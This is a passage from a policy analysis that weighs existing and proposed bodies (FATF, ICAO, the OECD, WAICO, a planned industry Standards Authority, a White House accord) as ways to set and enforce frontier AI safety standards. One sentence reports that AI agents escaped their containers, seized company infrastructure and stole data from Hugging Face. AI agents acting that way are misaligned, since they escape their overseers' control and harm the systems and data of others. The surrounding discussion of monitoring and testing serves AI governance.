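The objection about who makes the rules is harder to answer, because FATF's 40 members set standards for some 200 jurisdictions. The Austrian Finance Ministry's *Financial Action Task Force* states that non-members take part through regional groups and that countries with inadequate rules come under political pressure. The regional groups give non-members a voice, but the members make the final decisions. AI governance has a milder version of this problem. Gabriela Ramos's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026) notes that countries joining the Global Partnership on AI must endorse the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, even if they had no say in drafting them. The problem is milder because a country that dislikes those principles can stay out of the partnership with few consequences, whereas staying out of FATF's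 system can cut its banks off from international finance.

### Aviation, food and bank capital

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has 193 members, far more than FATF. It sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airports. Its council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that does not comply has to notify ICAO, so other states at least know where its practice differs. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited how well each state oversees its own aviation industry. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the auditors look at five areas of regulation, such as legislation, and three of implementation, such as whether the aviation authority resolves the safety problems it finds.

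The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an airline, but countries with large markets can refuse it entry. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, and two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking whether foreign authorities met ICAO's standards. If an authority fails, the airlines it oversees can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and those that don't yet fly there cannot start.

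Thailand faced action from both ICAO and the FAA. In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand licensed airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped new Thai charter flights that spring, ICAO published a warning in June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand in December. Thai Airways had already ended its last American route by then, so the Asian restrictions probably hurt Thailand more than the downgrade did. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, after Thailand had rechecked its airlines, but the FAA didn't restore the top rating until April 2025.

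International food standards gained their force from a trade agreement. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies founded in 1963, recommends limits on things like pesticide residues. Its standards were voluntary until the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety took effect in 1995. Since then, a country whose import rules conform to Codex has been presumed to comply with the agreement, while a country with stricter rules needs a scientific justification. In 1998, the European Union lost a WTO case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones that Codex had accepted. It kept the ban, and the United States responded with tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year.

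Once Codex standards could cost members money, votes on them became much more contentious. Members adopted the hormone limits by 33 votes to 29, and in 2012 they approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 to 67. An AI body whose tests determined who could sell models abroad should expect similar fights over technical details.

The Basel Committee, which sets capital requirements for banks, has the weakest penalties. The central bank governors of ten rich countries founded it in 1974, after a German bank failed, although Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) credits the G7 with creating it after the 2008 financial crisis. Its standards have no legal force until national regulators adopt them, and more than 100 countries adopted its first agreement, from 1988. Since 2012, members have also reviewed each other's rules. In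 2014 reviewers rated the European Union "materially non-compliant". European banks continued to operate normally, and the EU kept most of the exceptions the reviewers had criticised.

### Trager's AI standards body

The Carnegie Endowment wrote in March 2024 that the search for a single international AI institution had faded, less than a year after OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Trager revived the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, using the international bodies for money laundering (FATF), civil aviation (ICAO) and shipping (IMO) as models. His article opens with an attack in spring 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their containers, took over part of the company's infrastructure and stole private information from Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between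 the United States and China on the pace of AI, but thinks governments could set up a standards body within months through a summit or ministerial declaration.

The members would adopt safety standards together. Trager suggests that these could ban developing models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require states to make their companies accept monitoring and outside safety tests. A state might also have to ensure that AI develops its own successors only under strict supervision, and that someone can stop the process.

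The body would certify countries that meet the standards and publicly name those that don't. Reviewers would do much of their work by reading documents. For example, they could check whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents by reading American laws and executive orders, without visiting companies. For evidence of what companies actually do, Trager would use data from the firms that supply computing power to frontier developers and information that leading developers agree to share directly.

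Members would trade AI technology only with states that meet the criteria. They could refuse AI products and services whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and withhold advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. According to Trager, the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips.

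| Body | What it sets standards for | Who reviews states | What failure can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Measures against money laundering | Officials from other countries | Banks' extra checks or departure |
| ICAO | Civil aviation | ICAO's auditors, and separately the FAA | A freeze on new flights |
| Codex | Food | Nobody routinely; WTO judges if a state complains | Tariffs in retaliation |
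| Basel Committee | Banks' capital | Officials from other members | Mostly criticism |
| Trager's AI body | Safety of frontier AI | The body, partly with data from computing suppliers | Loss of AI imports, chips and cloud services |

Trager and colleagues worked out much of this design in 2023. Under their plan, states would license companies that train large models, the models themselves, and large data centres, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. A state without a capable regulator could ask the international body to monitor its companies for it. Because each member would usually rather leave punishment to the others, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic, and politicians would have to act to stop it.

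In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) focuses on one measure, which would allow only states with a certified system of regulation to import advanced chips. Chips are easier to stop at a border than software, as Trager and colleagues also acknowledge. A ban on AI products from a listed country would be hard to apply to an open-weight model that anyone can download, and even harder to apply to a car whose software such a model helped write.

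### Testing the design on frontier models

FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and Trager expects the same speed from an AI body. But checking whether countries follow the rules can still be slow. If a review of an AI regulator took as long as South Africa's, the models the reviewers had asked about would be obsolete before the country left the list. Numerical thresholds also go out of date quickly. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ computing operations in training as an example threshold for requiring a licence. A year later, Belfield reported that 10²⁶, a hundred times more, was becoming the standard.

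It would therefore be safer to rate things that change slowly, such as whether a regulator can see a model before release, block it, and hire people who understand it. The tests could change with every generation of models, but reviewers would still need a way to compare results. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* points out that governments, companies and research organisations increasingly develop their own methods, which makes comparison much harder.

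Frontier AI also has far fewer companies than banking. The world has thousands of banks, and a bank in a listed country usually has competitors elsewhere. Belfield expects frontier regulation to concern five to ten companies. With so few, rating the United States would largely mean rating how it supervises Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and refusing their models would deprive customers of much of the world's best AI. Having fewer companies does make supervision cheaper. Belfield also counts only one to three companies at many steps in the AI chip supply chain, which would make an export ban easier to organise than in most industries.

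Large aircraft are a closer comparison than banks, because two manufacturers, Boeing and Airbus, dominate the market. Other countries' regulators relied heavily on the FAA's approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, China grounded the plane within a day and Europe within two, before the FAA acted. Importing countries could overrule the home regulator, but only once the danger was obvious, and airlines could fly other planes in the meantime. A hospital or bank that relied on one developer's model might have no substitute ready.

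Most countries have no frontier developer, so certification there would mainly concern data centres and the resale of chips. The design may be most useful in these countries. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) describes how uneven enforcement of FATF's standards lets money launderers look for the weakest jurisdiction. An AI developer could similarly train its models in a country with lax rules. If the large markets refused products from that country, the move would no longer be profitable.

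FATF's reviews are most informative when they judge whether a regulator does its job, which is also where secrecy causes trouble. Laws are public, but reviewers can judge a regulator's work only by seeing some of its evidence, which for frontier models may include unreleased capabilities and ways around safeguards. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes. Certifying states partly meets that concern, because the home regulator keeps the sensitive material and foreign reviewers never need the weights. But the reviewers then have to trust the regulator's summary, much as readers of METR's report on Anthropic had to trust METR.

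Reviewers could still learn much without seeing secrets. They could ask how many qualified testers the regulator employs, whether it saw unredacted evidence, how long before a model's release it got access, and whether it has ever delayed a release. ICAO's auditors ask similar questions about aviation inspectors. A regulator that had never asked a developer to change anything would deserve a closer look. Trager's data from computing suppliers could show that someone had trained a very large model without declaring it, but not whether the model was safe.

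The United States is the hardest case and might not currently qualify for certification. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei proposed federal legislation on 30 November that would require risk assessments before training, require independent tests, and let the government block unsafe models. Congress has not enacted it. Chatham House sees no reason for the United States to restrain its AI industry through an international agreement when it could regulate at home.

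FATF has had mixed results with the United States. In 2016 reviewers gave it the lowest rating for failing to find out who really owns companies. Congress passed a law on this in January 2021, and FATF raised the rating in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from the law's main reporting duty. The United States had done well enough on other subjects to avoid the thresholds for listing, so FATF did not obviously favour it. But FATF decides by consensus, so it would be very difficult to list the United States against its will. SCSP, an American think tank, has proposed an AI body in which regulators would undergo peer review and states' votes would depend on how many qualifying AI companies they have. That would give the United States even more protection.

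An AI body would also have to enforce the rating. Suppose that refusing AI from a small listed country costs a member 1 unit, refusing it from the United States costs 10, and losing its own certification costs 4. The member will enforce the rules against the small country, because doing so costs less than losing certification. If the body lists the United States, the member will break the rules and accept the loss of certification, which is now the smaller cost. As members leave, certification becomes less valuable to those who remain, because they have fewer certified partners to trade with. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few large markets could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement.

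Export bans face a similar problem. American developers need Taiwanese chips, Korean memory and, indirectly, Dutch machines, so those suppliers could seriously harm them by acting together. But many of those products contain American technology, which gives the US government legal power over where they go. It can also retaliate by withholding AI models, as the shutdown in June showed. FATF can rely on banks' fear of American fines, but an AI body that listed the United States would face opposition from the government that imposes those fines.

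Milder penalties would be easier to sustain. When a country fails the FAA's review, the FAA bans only new flights, not existing ones. Similarly, members of an AI body could keep the American models they already use but refuse to buy new ones for their governments, hospitals and power companies until the United States met the standard. If a member lost 3 instead of 10 by enforcing the rule, it would rather enforce it than lose its certification. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr put forward in October, which also works through buyers. The EU and countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would open their combined markets only to companies whose models had passed pre-release tests and independent audits. A developer could then meet the conditions itself, even if its home state never adopted them.

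## Which existing bodies could set AI standards today?

Several existing bodies could write a standard for frontier models. But no multilateral body has a right to test a model before its release, and only the European Union can fine a developer, and only for models on its own market. Neither the certification body that Trager proposes nor the buyers' group that LaForge and Orr suggest exists yet, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may set up their own standards authority first. Six American companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

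| Body | Founded | Members | How it decides | Power over developers | Technical staff | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | August 2025 | 40 experts | The experts agree on a report | None | The experts, who have other jobs | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | All 193 UN members | Discussion, which the co-chairs summarise | None | None | None |
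| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 1865 | 194 states, with companies as non-voting members | Mostly consensus | None; its technical standards are voluntary | Engineers, plus members' experts | None |
| OECD, which runs the G7 reporting framework | 1961 | Just under 40 states | Consensus | None; companies report voluntarily | Policy analysts and statisticians | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | July 2026 | 38 founding states | No voting rule publicised | None reported | None reported | None reported |
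| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Consensus | None | Those of the national institutes | Through single institutes, if the developer agrees |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI (SC 42) | 2017 | National standards institutes | One vote per institute | None, unless a law or contract refers to the standard | Volunteers, mostly on their employers' time | None |
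| European committee on AI standards (JTC 21) | 2021 | European standards institutes | Votes weighted by country size | Indirect, through EU law | As for SC 42 | None |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Part of the European Commission | The Commission decides | Fines and market restrictions within the EU | More than 100 staff, including lawyers | Only by agreement |

### The United Nations

The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in a single resolution. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and may not study military uses of AI.

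The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which presented its first report in July. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), they deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This helps the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree about AI. It also prevents the panel from writing thresholds, because setting the level of capability at which a developer must add safeguards is a policy recommendation. The panel could still tell a standard-setter which tests give reliable results, perhaps in the brief it plans on how well different governance instruments work.

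According to the panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A multilateral standard that neither country accepted would therefore apply to very little frontier development.

The Global Dialogue has the widest membership of any AI forum. All 193 states could attend its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the second will be in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has not authorised any later sessions. In the consultations before the first session, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group that ranked help with building AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue meets for two days a year and cannot adopt rules, so it could not maintain an access rule like Anthropic's, which has changed several times since April.

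The ITU, which Singapore's foreign minister suggested as a source of technical standards, has much more relevant experience. Its study groups have written telecommunications standards for decades, and one is now working on AI benchmarks. But the ITU's main AI initiative this year, a commission launched in July, has a different priority, the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The commission has about 44 members, including heads of state and executives such as Jack Clark of Anthropic.

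A participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the UN could most plausibly act like an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions instead of writing new frameworks. That seems about right for now, although those institutions have little power over developers either.

### The OECD and the G7's questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 has no permanent staff, so the OECD manages the reporting. Since February 2025 companies have been able to fill in a common questionnaire on how they assess risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had taken part by the autumn of 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

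Each frontier safety framework has its own vocabulary, so a common questionnaire makes companies' practices easier to compare. But the OECD does not check the answers against a company's internal records, and a company that declines to answer faces no penalty. The commitments companies made to the Biden White House had the same weakness, because outsiders could score companies only on what they chose to disclose.

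The G7 countries and the OECD updated the framework in May 2026, fifteen months after its launch, which is quick for an international organisation. It now draws on more sources of data, and the OECD is encouraging companies to use its classification of AI incidents. However, the G7 leaders met at Évian in June and had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the leaders' final texts did not mention the process, according to Tanner and colleagues.

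### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to 千龙网's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29.

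The organisation is now starting work. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale* reports that it has 38 founding countries and that China, the first to ratify the agreement, will manage operations for now. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026. Russia's own acceptance has the same effective date, so the date may apply only to Russia.

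WAICO's announced tasks are to share experience and technology, help members align their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine. They do not include testing models or penalising developers. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that at the first summit, in Beijing in November, Iran's delegates asked for a department of AI ethics and for fair, affordable access to models and computing power. WAICO is unlikely to begin by restricting AI if its members mainly want more access to it.

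Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with Reuters' count of ten African founders. The first criticism is fair so far, but it may underrate what China could do with the organisation. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen are based in China, so a safety rule that WAICO adopted with Beijing's support could bind the most important group of developers outside the United States. Members could also make Chinese practice an informal standard by using Chinese models. WAICO has no comparable influence over Anthropic, which does not sell to Chinese-controlled companies and has its main markets elsewhere.

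### The safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes comes closest to multilateral testing, because some of its members already test frontier models before release. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. Britain coordinates the network, which its members renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

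The institutes have run joint exercises in which several of them test the same model and compare results. In the first, they used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download, and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later exercises covered AI agents working in several languages. This work is slow, but an evaluation norm can become a formal standard only if two competent testers get roughly the same result from the same model.

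Access to unreleased models goes to individual institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before a release and expressly rules out a licensing requirement. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether this scheme will contribute to CAISI's tests or run separately, because the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge.

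Outside evaluators usually get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Britain's institute therefore could not simply share an unreleased Claude model with its partners in Japan or Kenya. The network would need either the developer's consent to joint testing or an instruction from the developer's home state. It would also have to rely on a few well-staffed members, because most of the institutes are much smaller than Britain's, which has more than 100 technical staff.

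### ISO, IEC and the European committees

The formal standards bodies have the best-established procedures for writing and revising rules. The American standards institute provides the secretariat for SC 42, their joint committee on AI. Excluding abstentions, a draft international standard passes if at least two thirds of the votes by participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

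This procedure is slow even for vocabulary. SC 42 took up ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the main AI terms, at its first meeting in April 2018, and ISO and IEC published it in July 2022. OpenAI released its first GPT model two months after that meeting, and customers had been using GPT-3 for two years by the time the definitions came out. At that speed, a committee working on thresholds for cyberattacks would finish long after the models it was considering had been retired.

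ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for the organisation instead of the model, so they do not go out of date with each new model. A company has to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them regularly, keep records and correct its mistakes. Independent firms, not ISO, issue the certificates, and Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. The certificate confirms that Anthropic has a system for managing risks, but does not establish whether Mythos is safe to give to a particular bank.

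In Europe, a standard can have legal force without being compulsory. If the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards committees to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. The responsible committee, JTC 21, approved its first one only around the summer of 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. By then the EU had postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months, partly because the standards were late. Most of these standards concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but frontier models come under separate rules, which companies can meet by following the code of practice.

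The Commission has been able to enforce those separate rules through its AI Office since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU is the only body made up of states that has direct legal power over a frontier developer.

The main obligations under EU law begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, but the most dangerous capabilities may first appear in a model that only the company's own staff can use. The Commission also has little to act on when a developer holds a model back from Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos for months. EU law can therefore influence the terms on which a company sells a model in Europe, but it cannot make the company offer European banks the same access as American ones.

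### What a public regulator adds to FINRA

American developers and officials have looked to the securities industry for a faster solution. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that brokers fund. It took its present form in 2007 but operates under a 1938 law that let brokers form associations to police their own members, provided the associations registered with the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. It writes rules for them, examines their books, tests and registers their brokers, and can fine or expel those who break the rules.

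FINRA's penalties are effective because US law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to be members, so an expelled firm loses most of its business. FINRA's power comes from that law, and no private agreement among brokers could have replaced it.

The SEC supervises FINRA's rulemaking and discipline. FINRA files proposed rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. A disputed proposal can take up to 240 days. Routine changes can take effect at once, but the SEC may suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also inspect FINRA's work and amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Firms and brokers punished by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Public governors must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

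The courts have treated this supervision as a condition of FINRA's power. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body may not shut a company out of its industry without government review.

Supervision can also protect an industry body from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to agree on how they will compete. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that the SEC's control over brokers' commissions shielded a stock exchange's fixed rates from an antitrust suit. AI developers that agreed to delay dangerous models would want similar protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google are already being sued over an alleged agreement to reduce the quality of their products and the pace of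 improvement.

Without a public regulator, an AI version of FINRA would lack compulsory membership, outside approval of its rules, independent appeals and much of FINRA's legal protection. If it found that a member's model could help someone make a biological weapon and ordered the company to hold the model back, the company could refuse, be expelled and keep selling the model.

FINRA's record is also a reason not to rely too much on the model. Both FINRA and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, and neither discovered his investment fraud before the scheme collapsed in 2008. But the SEC at least had the authority to investigate what had gone wrong and demand changes, whereas no outsider would have that authority over a purely private body.

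### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modeled on FINRA. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process was shown to work, developers would have to complete it before releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis thought industry would have to provide most of the money for expert staff and large-scale testing. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

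By then, the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint body, but the effort had stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The administration told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry first. The three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch their safety group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

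The planned body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members wanted it to because they thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

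These tasks are well chosen. For example, "employee-like access" for evaluators means little until someone defines what an evaluator may see and publish. An industry body would also arrange access more easily than any multilateral body, because its founders own the models.

The Authority's weak point is enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what powers it would have. Its reach is also uncertain. According to 李, the founders did not expect the first round to cover Meta or most developers of open models, though a model that passed a certain threshold could bring its developer in later. Because the Authority would set that threshold, the three largest American developers would have a strong influence on which competitors had to undergo evaluation. For this reason, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of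 the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

Choosing independent leaders might ease that suspicion, but the shortlist shows that few people are qualified. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

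Three authors writing for the Council on Foreign Relations recommend letting industry pay for shared testing equipment but having only neutral funders pay for defining "safe" and "tested". They compare developers who pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They also expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards. Foreign spies would have a strong reason to target such a body, because it would have early access to every leading laboratory's models.

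The companies had not publicly launched the Authority by early December, and the September reports remain the best account of what it would do. Meanwhile, the White House gave three of the same tasks (writing standards, arranging audits and overseeing safety commitments) to a slightly larger group of companies.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The agreement is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

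Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to get into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outsider checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

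The coverage of training is important because EU law barely reaches that stage. But the auditor examines a company's controls and does not test the model. An auditor might confirm, without repeating the test, that a company tests for biological risks and records the results. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. Six companies could hire six auditors, who might reach incompatible conclusions.

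For two months the accord had no dates. On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for introducing technical controls |
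| End of January 2027 | Apply minimum standards to the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and probably before the Standards Authority can say who qualifies as an auditor. The early auditors will therefore have to work largely from each company's own rules. They also have no deadline for finishing. The White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) commits the companies to the minimum standards but says only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting on time.

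The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "no substitute for hard law" and gave the companies a lot of freedom. The Center for AI Safety also thought that the four commitments went little further than what leading developers had already promised. It considered the promise to meet regularly and set standards together more important, because the White House's support might reduce the antitrust risk of such meetings. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, since the accord falls far short of the statutory supervision that protected the stock exchange in 1975.

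Still, the accord has advantages over the Standards Authority. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had resisted a regulator, signed it. The public can also check whether companies have kept some of their promises, such as having an auditor on 1 January. And the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

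Dario Amodei, one of the signatories, already wants to go further. On 30 November he proposed legislation that would let the US government temporarily halt the development of a dangerous model, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. None of the bodies in this comparison has that power, and the legislation would give it only to the US government.

### Who can do which task

The table compares the bodies on the five tasks involved in maintaining a standard for frontier models. The last three entries are not multilateral bodies.

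| Body | Writing | Testing | Certifying | Enforcing | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | No; they supply evidence and discussion | No | No | No | No |
| ITU | Yes, voluntary technical standards | No | No | No | Yes, but slowly |
| OECD and G7 | Yes, a code and a questionnaire | No | No | No | Yes; the last update took 15 months |
| WAICO | Possibly | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it | Possibly |
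| Network of safety institutes | Testing methods only | Through national institutes, with consent | No | No | Yes, for testing methods |
| EU, with its standards committees | Yes | Models on its market | Some high-risk systems, but not frontier models | Yes, on its own market | Yes, but slowly |
| ISO/IEC | Yes | No | Other firms certify a company's management | No | Yes, usually over years |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Yes | Undecided | Auditors' qualifications | Not set out | Yes |
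| White House accord | Yes, by the companies together | Auditors check controls | No | No | Yes, by the companies together |

No multilateral body can now test an unreleased frontier model without the developer's consent, certify that a frontier model is safe, or enforce a rule on a developer worldwide. None has shown that it can revise a standard within weeks. Testing and enforcement depend mostly on law, and the United States could supply much of the missing authority by requiring its developers to admit foreign testers and comply with their findings. Certification is also a scientific problem, because benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the maximum, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. A new treaty could fund research on that problem but would not solve it.

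## Under what conditions would states and companies agree to a transition?

A transition needs the consent of the leading developers and of their home state, the United States. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for common standards under American leadership, and leaders from 20 countries asked for an international institution. The US government refused. Political scientists have studied similar offers and refusals in trade, finance and technical standards. Lloyd Gruber's work on states that can act alone fits Washington's position, and Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's work on private standard-setting fits the companies' position, but no single theory explains both.

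### Five theories of why control changes hands

In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry compared the settlements after 1815, 1919 and 1945 to explain why the winners of major wars sometimes limit their own power. A winner is unusually strong for a while, and it can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that restrict what it can do. With such institutions, weaker states have less reason to fear arbitrary treatment and more reason to accept the winner's leadership, so the winner needs fewer resources to keep order. The institutions also preserve some of its advantages after its power has declined. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at making this bargain, because outsiders can watch and lobby an open government and so have more reason to believe its promises.

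On this theory, the United States, or a company such as Anthropic, should offer to limit itself while it is still ahead. It might guarantee that a bank in Frankfurt keeps its access to Mythos even if US policy changes. But allies would have to believe the guarantee, and after the June 2026 order cut off foreign users within hours, they would probably want an act of Congress rather than a letter from the commerce secretary.

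Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) argues that states sometimes join an institution even though they would prefer that it had never been created. Some states can set up an institution that benefits them whether or not others join, an ability Gruber calls go-it-alone power. Once the institution exists, staying out leaves the others worse off than before, so they join. Mexico, for example, sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada had already signed one. The leader does not have to threaten anyone, and wide membership does not prove that the members are better off. For AI, Gruber's theory suggests that the United States will write a standard with a few willing partners and that other countries will adopt it to keep buying American models and chips.

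Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the power to set global standards comes mainly from market size. A government with a large home market can insist on its own standard because foreign companies would rather meet it than lose the sales. He counted the United States and the European Union as the great powers of regulation. If they agree and other countries don't strongly object, the world gets a common standard that works. If they agree and others object, they act through a club they control, as they did on money laundering. If they disagree, each may recruit allies for a rival standard, or everyone may sign a text that nobody enforces, which Drezner calls a sham standard. In AI, China is also a great power because it has a huge market and its own developers. Drezner's theory implies that a working global standard is unlikely while the three disagree, even if many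 smaller states want one.

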